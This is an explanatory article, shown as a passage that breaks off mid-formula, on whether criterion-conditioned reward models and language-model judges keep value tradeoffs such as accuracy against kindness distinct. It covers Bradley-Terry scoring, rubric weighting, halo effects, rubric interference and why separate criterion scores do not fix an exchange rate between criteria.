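# Can criterion-conditioned reward models represent value tradeoffs without collapsing them into one scale?

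## Reward models, stated criteria and what "one scale" means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares an AI system's responses. Developers use the results to train the system or to choose among its responses. An ordinary reward model rates how good a response is overall. A criterion-conditioned reward model also takes a criterion stated in words, such as accuracy or kindness, and rates the response on that criterion alone. The same response can then score high on accuracy and low on kindness.

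Developers want a separate score for each criterion because values conflict, and a single overall score hides how the model weighed them. But training requires a choice about which response to reinforce, so the scores eventually have to be combined, and information about the conflict can be lost at that step. It can also be lost earlier if the model doesn't distinguish between the criteria.

### Scores from choices

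Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026) describes the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to those choices. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can also skip the optimisation and use the reward model to select the highest-scoring of several responses.

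The data in this recipe holds choices, because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to give calibrated marks. To get from choices to scores, developers nearly always assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

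The log-odds of the choice equal the difference between the two scores. With equal scores, each response has an even chance of being chosen. With a gap of 1, the higher-scored response has about a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. For each recorded choice, training computes the loss −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is large when the rejected response has the higher score, and adjusts the model to reduce it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

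The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score for a given prompt changes no predicted choice, so the zero point is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that, with a fixed set of items, the choices determine even these differences only if the comparisons link all the items into one connected network.

Suitable scores may also not exist. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that they exist exactly when each response can be given a positive number such that, for every pair, the odds of one beating the other equal the ratio of their numbers. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 70% of the time. The log-odds would have to equal score differences, which add up to zero around the cycle, but here they add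 up to about 2.5, so no three scores fit. The fitting procedure still returns scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data, in a standard statistical measure of distance. If each pair appears equally often, that model gives A, B and C the same score, despite the strong preference within each pair.

### Adding a criterion

A criterion-conditioned reward model scores response y to prompt x under criterion c, written r(x, y | c). Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They note that annotators who compare two responses agree with one another only about 65% of the time, partly because the question "which is better?" leaves open what matters. They propose stating the missing context and then asking for a preference under it. In one entry in their dataset, a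 user wants a short essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first draft is better under a criterion about verified nutritional and historical facts, but the second is better under one about the economic impact on the food industry. For every context in the dataset, there is another that reverses the preference.

Pitis and colleagues mostly have models score each response alone and then compare the scores. This is the simplest form of r(x, y | c), but *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) points out that reward modeling can also work on pairs or whole lists of responses.

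A pairwise model reads two responses together and returns a verdict. *MatrixReward* (2026), a method for training on open-ended writing, prompts a language-model judge (a general language model instructed to score or compare) to compare two responses on a single dimension and answer A, B or tie. A tie counts as half a win for each. Comparing every pair takes much more computation as the number of responses grows. For k responses, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts up to k(k−1)/2 comparisons, or k scores if each response is scored separately. Comparing every pair in a group of four therefore takes six comparisons, while scoring them separately takes four scores.

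List models take all the candidate responses at once. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a list model of the same name that receives a principle in plain language, a prompt and a set of candidates, and outputs its reasoning, a score for each candidate and a ranking from best to worst. The principle can combine several criteria and state which has priority, in which case the model merges them internally.

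A rubric is a list of criteria for checking a single response. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) write the basic rubric reward as a weighted sum of the response's scores on each criterion. They also allow other outputs, such as a vector with one entry per criterion or just a preference label. Rubrics can be combined with pairwise comparison, as in *OpenRubrics* (2025), where one model writes a rubric and another uses it to compare two responses.

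### Accuracy against kindness

Suppose a patient asks about the prognosis of a serious illness. Response A gives the survival figures directly and does little to soften them. Response B is vaguer about the numbers and gentler in tone. A criterion-conditioned reward model might score them, out of 10, as follows.

| | Accuracy | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 9 | 4 |
| Response B | 6 | 6 |

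Neither response dominates the other, meaning that neither is at least as good on both criteria and better on one, so the four scores alone don't determine which response is better. The most common way to choose between them is to compare weighted sums. If accuracy has weight w and kindness has weight 1 − w, response A totals 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w. Response B totals 6 for any w because it scores 6 on both criteria. So A wins when w is above 0.4, B wins when w is below 0.4, and they tie at 0.4.

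Choosing A over B is a tradeoff because it accepts a loss of 2 points of kindness for a gain of 3 points of accuracy. The exchange rate is how many points of accuracy make up for losing one point of kindness. Under the weighted sum, it equals (1 − w)/w. At w = 0.4 the rate is 1.5, which matches A's gain of 3 points for 2, so A and B tie. At w = 0.5 the rate is 1 and A wins, 6.5 to 6. At w = 0.25 the rate is 3 and A loses, 5.25 to 6.

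The tradeoff depends on the weights w, which papers define differently. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), they express how important each quality is in a given situation, so accuracy should far outweigh politeness for questions that depend on knowledge. Pitis and colleagues use probabilities instead. When a prompt leaves the context open, they average the scores under each possible context, weighted by how likely the user is to have meant it. A weight of 0.4 on accuracy is then the chance that this patient wants accuracy. But a doctor may be quite sure that the patient wants both the truth and some gentleness, and still not know how much of one to give up for the other.

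Real rubrics often leave out the weights w. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two answers explain how to get to a campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost; the other picks a single option and stays within twelve words. Each passes two of the four criteria and fails the other two. If each criterion the first answer passes has a weight of 0.35 and each of the others has 0.15, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. The rubric is consistent with both weightings, so it doesn't determine which answer should win.

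Operations researchers have studied tables like these since the 1960s, under the name of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA). They usually work on decisions such as where to build a power plant, where cost, safety and public acceptance conflict and no option is best on everything. Some construct a value function that gives each option a total, while others compare options pair by pair without such a function, which is called outranking. Their theorems apply to reward models because they concern the table of scores and the rule for merging it, whether an engineer or a language model produced the scores. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) already uses the analytic hierarchy process, a standard MCDA method, to merge a language model's scores, and Pan and colleagues take their test for a supported winner from MCDA. But MCDA normally assumes a decision-maker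 who can answer questions about what they would give up for what, and a reward model has no such person to consult during a training run. Its weights come from a designer's guess, a statistical fit or another model.

### One number is not the same as one exchange rate

When a reward model scores responses separately, r(x, y | kindness) is a single scale by construction. Each response gets one number, so the scores rank all the responses, possibly with ties but without cycles. No experiment could show otherwise. The open question is how the scores for all the criteria, such as r(x, y | accuracy) and r(x, y | kindness), behave together. They give each response a list of numbers, and such lists have no natural order. The tradeoff therefore stays intact until something uses the lists to reach an overall judgment.

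The other forms can give results that don't fit on a single scale, even under one criterion. A pairwise model can rate A kinder than B, B kinder than C, and C kinder than A. A list model can change its ordering of A and B when a third candidate is added (known in MCDA as rank reversal). Neither behavior is obviously desirable.

Even if each response ends up with one number, that number need not be the weighted sum that critics of scalar rewards tend to picture. Columbia University's *Choice, Preferences and Utility* states an old theorem of choice theory that a ranking of finitely many options can be expressed as numbers if and only if it is complete and transitive. Complete means that of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. One way to get the numbers is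 to score each option by how many options it is at least as good as, including itself. A better option gets a higher score because, by transitivity, it beats or equals everything that a worse one does, plus itself.

The theorem applies however the ranking was produced. Suppose the rule is "judge each response by its weaker side", so that the reward is the lower of the two scores. A gets 4 and B gets 6. A third response, C, reverses A's scores, with 4 on accuracy and 9 on kindness. It also gets 4, so B comes first. No weighted sum can put B first among these three, because B beats A only if the weight on accuracy is below 0.4 and beats C only if that weight is above 0.6. Yet the rule still gives each response a single number. It also has no constant exchange rate between accuracy and kindness. Starting from B, no gain in accuracy makes up for losing even one point of kindness.

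The theorem does not hold in general without the condition "finitely many." Under a lexicographic ranking, one value has absolute priority and the other only breaks ties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function represents such a ranking when the amounts vary continuously. This hardly constrains a reward model, because there are only finitely many responses of limited length. For example, if accuracy and kindness are each scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, the weighted sum 11 × accuracy + kindness gives accuracy absolute priority.

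So a single scale can represent a good deal of structure, but not preferences that form a cycle or pairs of responses that have no ranking.

### Three kinds of collapse

Collapse, then, has to mean that the rewards lose tradeoff structure present in the values, not merely that the output is a number. This can happen in three ways, and each leaves different evidence.

The model may ignore the criterion, so that changing c from accuracy to kindness leaves the order of the responses unchanged. The prognosis pair tests this directly, since A should win under accuracy and B under kindness. If the same response wins both times, the label on the score is meaningless. Pitis and colleagues use a stronger test, a criterion that calls for nonsense and random ratings. A model that follows it should agree with the usual preferences only half the time. Partial failures are harder to spot. *Making Evaluation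 Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes reward models that write sensible criteria but then rate whichever response they score higher overall as better on every one. Such a model would rate A as both more accurate and kinder than B, so the conflict between the two criteria would be lost before any scores were combined. The paper's remedy is a separate model that checks each verdict, seeing only one criterion at a time and not the final preference.

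A model can also follow every criterion and still exchange values at one fixed rate. Comparing the same tradeoff at different points on the scale can reveal this. A scores 3 points higher than B on accuracy and 2 points lower on kindness. The same differences separate a response with 9 on accuracy and 1 on kindness from one with 6 and 3. A weighted sum with fixed weights treats the two cases alike, so if it ranks A above B, it must also rank the 9-and-1 response above the 6-and-3 one. Many people would accept some bluntness in the first case but refuse outright cruelty in the second. If they do, and the points mean the same thing at both ends of the scale, the fixed rate misses part of how they weigh accuracy against kindness. If they do trade the two at a constant rate, the fixed rate loses nothing. The same check works across patients, for instance with one who wrote "just give me the numbers".

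The last possibility is a forced ranking, where the model imposes a strict order that the values don't provide. It would then confidently pick a winner on a pair that the stated criteria don't decide. Pan and colleagues tested for this by giving language-model judges the exact result on each of five criteria, so the judges didn't need to read the responses. The judges were told to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and otherwise to report the pair as undetermined. Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, handled every clear case correctly. On 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, they still named winners between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. When the order of the two responses was swapped, 577 of these choices stayed with the same response. All 577 favored the response that won on more criteria,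 although the instructions had explicitly banned choosing that way.

Models that reasoned first broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on a similar test. Reasoning helped less on ordinary text with no stated tradeoff rule, where GPT-6.1-sol left out the premise behind its decision in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. All of these cases lack an instruction that a declared set of weights would supply. The harder cases are those in which someone knows everything relevant about two responses and still finds them incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A declared weight would still produce a winner, but it would give no one a reason to believe that response was better.

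## Does the model follow the stated criterion?

A reward model can do well on a test of a criterion without using the criterion. For example, if the more accurate of two responses is usually also clearer and better liked, a model that picks whichever response people generally like will seem to judge accuracy. Preference Bench, a set of about 2,000 comparisons, each with a stated criterion, has this weakness. When Pitis and colleagues tested an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model on it, the model agreed with 89.4% of the labels without the criterion and 91.5% with it.

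### Pairs that reverse

Pitis and colleagues avoided this problem by using every pair of responses twice, under two criteria that favor opposite responses, as with the two pineapple essays. The prompt and responses are the same both times, so only the criterion can predict the label.

The loss shows what this does to training. A model that ignores the criterion has the same score gap d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) in both examples. One label favors y₁ and the other favors y₂, so the total Bradley-Terry loss is

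−log σ(d) − log σ(−d).

This loss is smallest at d = 0, where it is about 1.39, so a model that ignores the criterion can do no better than call every pair a tie. A model that uses the criterion can favor y₁ by 3 under one criterion and y₂ by 3 under the other, which lowers the loss to about 0.10. Training therefore pushes the model to use the criterion. In a test built the same way, any model that ignores the criterion scores about 50%.

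GPT-4 Turbo wrote 10,167 paired samples for training and 1,000 for testing, and no prompt appears in both sets. One version of the data states the criterion in a sentence, while the other describes a scenario from which the model must infer what matters. For the second pineapple draft, the scenario is a student preparing for a business studies competition. In a blind check of 100 samples from each version, people agreed with 97% of the labels for the sentences and 95% for the scenarios.

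| Agreement with the labels (%) | No criterion | One-sentence criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, 7B | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| The same model after reversal training | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |

The ordinary reward model already followed most criteria without special training on them. Reversal training cut its error rate from about 13% to 1.5% on the one-sentence criteria, and from 25% to 4% on the scenarios.

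Pitis and colleagues made these cases easy on purpose, to keep out pairs with a doubtful label. In the pineapple entry, the word "economic" appears in both the criterion and the correct draft, so a model could get the right answer by matching words. A high score shows that the criterion affects the result, but not that the model could tell a kind answer from a merely polite one.

Criteria that go against general quality are harder to follow. Pitis and colleagues added their nonsense criterion to pairs from Preference Bench and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. Under this criterion, agreement with the original labels should fall to 50%. The ordinary 7B model still agreed with 80.8% of the labels on Preference Bench and 66.7% on Chatbot Arena, so it was mostly rating the responses as usual. After reversal training, agreement was 54.2% and 53.5%.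 The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct fell to 28.9% on Preference Bench, well below chance. It may have been rewarding nonsense, which the criterion also requires, instead of rating at random.

Another criterion called for bad examples and instructed the model to rate poor responses higher, which would reverse its usual preferences. Without a criterion, the reversal-trained model agreed with Chatbot Arena voters 77.2% of the time, so a complete reversal would have lowered agreement to about 23%. With the criterion, agreement fell only to 51.8%. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell further, from 72.0% to 39.3%. Both models therefore ended up between their usual preferences and a complete reversal. Both are from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may well do better.

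The trained model could depart from its defaults when given more natural instructions. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo relabel the test pairs from the standpoint of five invented users. For two of these users, the trained model agreed with the new labels on 31.3% and 37.0% of pairs without a profile, which is worse than guessing. With the profile, agreement rose to 81.5% and 80.1%.

### Criteria behind real choices

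Tests on synthetic pairs don't show whether the method works on responses that nobody wrote to fit a criterion. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, started from 10,794 comparisons by users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) on creative and everyday requests. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote criteria that would explain preferring the first response, then criteria that would explain preferring the second. Each pair became two training examples with opposite labels.

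For such requests, the choice between two responses can often depend on the criterion. Two annotators reread 50 of the pairs and found both responses acceptable in more than 92% of them. Standard reward models, which get no criterion, matched the users' choices only 60% to 69% of the time.

Jia and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these examples and tested it on topics and kinds of criteria excluded from training. It picked the response that the criterion favored 97.27% of the time, compared with 91.96% for GPT-4.1 prompted with the same criteria. The results on new topics are more informative when split into cases where the criterion agrees with the user's original choice and cases where it opposes it, as shown below.

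| Accuracy (%) | Criterion agrees with the user's choice | Criterion opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 86.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on reversed pairs | 97.0 | 97.5 |

All the prompted judges do worse when the criterion goes against what the user chose. Jia and colleagues attribute this to alignment training, which they say teaches models the crowd's average preferences and so biases judgments that should depend only on the criterion. Training on reversed pairs removed the gap. As a control, they trained the same model without the criteria. It scored 64.6% where the label agreed with the user's choice and 35.4% where it didn't, an average of 50%.

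When Jia and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model to score each response alone, it averaged about 71% across all their tests, compared with about 95% for the version that reads both responses together. A joint model less than half the size still reached about 90%. They argue that a criterion such as "detailed responses with in-depth analysis" has no absolute standard, so a model needs the other response to judge whether this one is detailed. The model that Pitis and colleagues trained also scores responses alone but did not show this weakness, perhaps because its test pairs were so clear-cut. If the pattern holds on messier data, developers will have to choose between joint reading, which follows the criteria better, and separate scoring, which guarantees a consistent ranking under each criterion. A joint model can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

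Jia and colleagues then used their model to rank 12 chatbots on 522 user requests, once with a preference for in-depth analysis and once with a preference for short, readable answers. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of −0.83, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means exactly reversed ones. DeepSeek-R1 went from first place to last, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from last to first. This is a very clear response to the criterion, though length is among the easiest qualities to detect in a text.

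The user chose between the two responses, but GPT-4o wrote the criteria after reading both, and no person judged the pair under those criteria. High accuracy therefore means that the model agrees with GPT-4o about which response fits GPT-4o's own description. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges of responses to prompts with images, takes its labels from people. Annotators record a separate preference on the same pair for each criterion, and the benchmark aims in part to measure whether judges detect conflicts between those preferences.

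### Principles taken from human feedback

People also supply criteria when they explain what they liked or disliked. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) uses written feedback from more than 7,000 annotators. A language model extracted principles from each comment, such as "accuracy of information" or "code readability", and recorded whether the response fulfilled them. The model had to cite the passage that supported each answer. The researchers kept only the principles for which every annotator of the response had made a similar point, about 100,000 out of 1.2 million.

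With this data they trained a reward model to answer "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a response fulfills a principle. The reward is

r(x, y | c) = log P(Yes) − log P(No).

A score of zero here means that the model assigns "Yes" and "No" equal probability, whereas the zero of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. The score measures the model's confidence that the response fulfills the principle. If the principle is kindness, a response that is clearly but only slightly kind can therefore score higher than one that is probably very kind.

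Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to test the model. It has 487 pairs in which three annotators all agreed that one response fulfills a given principle and the other doesn't. The principle-conditioned model chose correctly 91.6% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses, with no access to the principle, scored 89.5%.

So PrincipleBench has the same weakness as Preference Bench. It never repeats a pair under a principle that favors the other response, and a model that judges general quality well gets nearly everything right. Stating the principle seems to help most when the principle is narrow. On avoiding repetition, the conditioned model scored 100% and the Bradley-Terry model 89.7%. On the accuracy principle, the Bradley-Terry model was slightly ahead, 91.5% to 89.4%. But the 487 pairs are spread over seven principles, so a few pairs can produce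 such differences.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is better evidence that the principle matters. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs judged mostly on correctness, the model scored 76.3% when given a principle suited to each category and 70.9% when given "accuracy of information" for every category.

Models that reason before they judge did worse on PrincipleBench. The reasoning version by Wang and colleagues scored 83.8%, and RewardAnything, the list model from the previous section, scored 73.5%. The researchers suspect that such models overweight correctness when the principle is about something else, because they learned to reason on mathematics and code, where only correctness counts. RewardAnything also scored lower partly because models that compare responses were scored more strictly. They had to judge correctly with the responses in both orders.

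### Changing one criterion in a rubric

In practice, a criterion is often one of several in a rubric, and the model gives a single verdict covering all of them. Testing a criterion by itself doesn't show whether the model still uses it when others are present. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging in Latent Space* by changing one criterion and leaving the rest alone.

The researchers used 398 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. For one criterion in each rubric, the language model GLM-5.2 wrote a paraphrase and a replacement that changed the meaning to favor a particular response. A fresh call to GLM-5.2 checked the edits, and the researchers kept a pair only if both calls identified the same response as the favored one. In one example, the user asks who created Superman. One response answers in a sentence, and the other adds the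 publisher and the date of the first comic. The original criterion calls for a concise response, the paraphrase for a brief one, and the changed criterion for thorough and enriching detail.

The paraphrase serves as a control because new wording alone might change the model's verdict. If it did, a shift after the criterion changed would be weak evidence that the model follows the criterion. Changing the criterion moved the log-odds toward the favored response by 4.58 on average, enough to raise a 50% probability to about 99%. The paraphrase had a much smaller effect.

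The judge, LatentGRM, reasons in a sequence of internal vectors instead of written text. This let Yuan and colleagues check whether the criterion had affected the reasoning or only the final step. They gave the judge the original rubric again, but inserted the vectors it had produced under the changed rubric. The verdict still moved by 2.75 on average, which means that much of the effect comes through the reasoning. The judge clearly responded to what the criterion meant, but the study tested one small judge with one edit per rubric, and the average can hide pairs that hardly moved.

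### Do the scores stay separate?

A model can respond to every change of criterion and still let its judgment on one criterion affect its score on another. If it raised Response A's kindness score from 4 to 7 because A handled the survival figures well, A would beat Response B on both criteria, and no choice of weights could restore the conflict between them.

In human raters this is called the halo effect, where an overall impression influences the marks for separate qualities. Marks that rise and fall together are not enough to show a halo effect, because the qualities themselves may be correlated. A student who writes correct sentences often builds good arguments too, and an honest rater would then give high marks for both.

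Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used a method from educational testing that tries to separate the two. It starts with a Rasch model, which predicts the mark a judge will give from how good the essay is, how strict the judge is and how hard the criterion is. If P(k) is the probability of a mark in category k, the usual form is

log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = essay quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − threshold for k.

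The residual is the part of a mark that these general factors don't explain. It equals the actual mark minus the predicted mark, divided by the spread the model predicts. Each judge's residual halo is the correlation between residuals on two criteria, averaged over all pairs of criteria. If it is zero, a surprisingly high mark for grammar doesn't help predict whether the mark for argument will also be surprisingly high.

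The model gives each essay a single level of quality, based on all the raters. A rater who thinks an essay is better than the other raters do will therefore have positive residuals on every criterion, and the method counts this as halo even if that rater is right.

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data. Twelve language-model judges then scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five criteria. Their residual halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human raters averaged about 0.15, which suggests that the judges had more halo than people, although the human raters marked different essays, in English, on different criteria.

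Sunkavalli had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and for each set of essays fitted one Rasch model to the judges' and human raters' scores together. This comparison gave the opposite result.

| Residual halo | Essay set 7 | Essay set 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judges | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) |
| Two trained human raters | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

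No judge exceeded the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli still treats the question as unresolved. The matched comparison was unplanned and followed a reviewer's objection to the first result. The figures also depend heavily on which raters the model includes. The same human raters had residual halo between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model covered only humans, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the judges. Comparing halo figures across studies would therefore be a mistake.

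A judge can also match experts on average but differ from them on particular pairs of criteria. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two language-model judges with experts and crowd workers who scored the same summaries on four criteria. Overall, the judges kept the criteria apart about as well as the experts and much better than the crowd, but they grouped them differently. The paper measures this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when two sets of scores agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. For the judge Gemma 3, scores for coherence and fluency tended to move together (0.53), while the experts' did not (−0.17). The pattern reversed for consistency and fluency (−0.42 for Gemma 3 and 0.43 for the experts). A judge like this would report conflicts that the experts don't find and miss some that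 they do. The paper also decodes scores from the judges' internal activity, and warns that scores that move together don't show which criteria a judge separates internally.

### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric

The simplest way to reduce halo is to ask about each criterion in a separate call. Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges. Residual halo fell for five of them, and the median dropped from 0.31 to 0.16. Some halo remained, as one would expect, because the judge still reads the whole essay each time and can form a general impression.

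Separate calls also prevent the other criteria in the prompt from affecting the verdict. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, lists independent criteria among the defining properties of a rubric, but judges often don't treat criteria as independent. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests whether the verdict on a criterion, for a fixed response, stays the same regardless of the other criteria on the list, as it should. The researchers had each judge assess every criterion alone and then all of them in one pass. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed rubrics, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave fully matching verdicts for only 36% of conversations.

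Random variation doesn't explain this, since the judges gave the same result at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated an evaluation. The 36% should be read alongside the match rate for individual verdicts, which was 88.7%. With up to ten criteria per conversation, a change in about one verdict in nine affects most conversations. On FLASK, which has only three criteria but uses a five-point scale, 70.1% of this model's individual scores matched.

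Some of this influence could be reasonable. For example, a judge might count a longer answer as concise if the rubric also asks for complete citations. But the order of the criteria shouldn't matter, and the researchers show a case where reordering them reverses a verdict.

Training judges on their own single-criterion judgments reduced the problem. The judge first writes an assessment of the whole rubric. A slowly updated copy of the judge then processes each part of that assessment given only the relevant criterion, and training moves the judge's word probabilities toward the copy's. On scientific questions, the share of fully matching results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 22% to 59%. On HealthBench, the 32-billion-parameter model stayed at 36%. Because the training target comes from the model's own judgments, greater consistency doesn't necessarily make the judge more accurate.

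In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on nine datasets. They tested the language-model judges both one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric, and their main conclusions were the same for both. On all seven datasets with graded criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For essays by English learners, average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unstated habits of the human raters may account for part of this gap. Even so, a judge's scores can keep the criteria distinct and still measure something different from what people mean by them.

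### Following a criterion without knowing its price

Reversed pairs give strong evidence that a model uses the stated criterion, at least for the kinds of responses in the test. They contain no information about how much of one criterion to trade for another, because each label depends only on which response is better on the stated criterion.

Jia and colleagues come closest to testing a tradeoff when they give the model a list of criteria and replace some with ones that favor the other response. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 72.1% on this test, while their trained model's fell only from 97.5% to 93.5%. But they counted every criterion as equally important and left most of the original ones in place, so the correct response is always the one that more criteria favor, and a model can get full marks by counting. This sets a kind of one-for-one exchange rate between criteria, but the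 researchers chose it themselves, without users saying that, for example, a livelier tone was worth exactly as much as a clearer structure.

The rubric edits by Yuan and colleagues don't reveal a rate either, because a large shift in the verdict may mean that the criterion has a large weight or that the two responses differ greatly on it.

Suppose we double all the kindness scores from a reward model that scores each response separately. Response B would still score higher for kindness, and Response A for accuracy. Neither the model's accuracy on reversed pairs nor the correlation between its kindness and accuracy scores would change. But in a weighted sum with the old weights, a given loss of kindness would lower the total by twice as much.

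## Why separate scores do not fix an exchange rate

Doubling the kindness scores can change which response wins. In the prognosis example, Response A scores 9 on accuracy and 4 on kindness, while Response B scores 6 on both. With equal weights, A beats B by 13 to 12. If the kindness scores double, A gets 9 + 8 = 17 and B gets 6 + 12 = 18, so B wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about either response. The winner depends on how much a point of kindness counts relative to a point of accuracy, which may be an accident of the training data.

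### What sets the size of a point

Suppose annotators judge which response is more accurate, or which is kinder, but never which is better overall. The zero point of the Bradley-Terry scores is then arbitrary for each prompt and each criterion. This doesn't affect rankings by weighted sum, because adding a constant to all the kindness scores for a prompt raises every response's total by the same amount. But it can change rankings under rules that compare scores across criteria, such as using the lower of the two scores as the reward. If A scores 9 on accuracy and 4 on kindness, and B scores 6 on both, B wins by 6 to 4. If we add 5 to both responses' kindness scores, A wins by 9 to 6.

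The size of a point is a separate problem. A more general formula includes the noise in people's judgments:

P(y₁ beats y₂ on c) = σ((u₁ − u₂) / s),

where u₁ and u₂ are the qualities of the two responses on the criterion, and s is larger when judgments are noisier. Doubling the qualities and the noise together leaves every probability the same, so choices can't separate them. The Bradley-Terry model simply sets s to 1, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows by deriving it from a broader family of models. A Bradley-Terry score is therefore a quality divided by the noise in judging that quality. Economists meet the same limit when they infer what consumers value from what they choose. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) explains that their standard model, the logit, recovers utility only up to scale.

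If the numbers in the example are Bradley-Terry scores, the 3-point gap in accuracy means that about 95% of annotators would call A more accurate, and the 2-point gap in kindness means that about 88% would call B kinder. If clearer instructions made annotators more consistent about kindness, the kindness gap would grow, even though the responses were the same and kindness mattered no more to the patient.

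| Annotators who call B kinder | Kindness gap | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2 | A ahead by 1 |
| 95% | 3 | Tie |
| 98% | 4 | B ahead by 1 |

When two criteria conflict, adding Bradley-Terry scores favors the response whose advantage more annotators recognize. This creates an exchange rate that nobody chose, based on agreement, which is a poor guide to importance. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements that nearly everyone would notice: fixing an obvious spelling error and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Annotators would almost unanimously prefer the improved response in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

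The unit can be even more arbitrary in practice. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which can't show how often people would agree. If the labels on a criterion never conflict, the training loss keeps falling as the score gaps widen. The size of the unit then depends on when training stops and how strongly the loss penalizes large scores. Training one network on all the criteria doesn't solve this, because each comparison still involves only one criterion.

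More single-criterion comparisons wouldn't determine the exchange rate. Two doctors could agree on every comparison of accuracy and every comparison of kindness, with the same consistency, yet disagree about which of two responses to send a patient. Their single-criterion data would be identical, so no method could recover both doctors' exchange rates from it.

Whitfill and Slocum prove a similar result for tradeoffs between prompts. No training algorithm that learns only which response is better on each prompt can always select the model the developer prefers. In their example, one model is slightly better on two prompts, while the other avoids a critical medical error on a third. Counting wins selects the first model, even though the second is far more valuable.

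### Equal weights, unequal gains

Rubric scores have a related problem. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied language-model judges that answer whether a response satisfies each criterion. The score D is log P(Yes) − log P(No), the formula that Wang and colleagues used for their principles. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain as the average score of responses that truly satisfy it, minus the average score of those that don't:

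Δₖ = E[Dₖ | satisfied] − E[Dₖ | not satisfied].

With K equally weighted criteria, satisfying criterion k raises the reward by Δₖ/K on average, where Δₖ is the average gain in that criterion's score. For Mistral-7B on PointRubric, a dataset with a true label for every criterion, these gains had a mean of about 22 and a standard deviation of about 9, so criteria with equal weights had quite unequal effects on the reward.

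Now take two responses, i and j, where i satisfies more criteria. The difference between their rewards splits exactly into three parts:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E.

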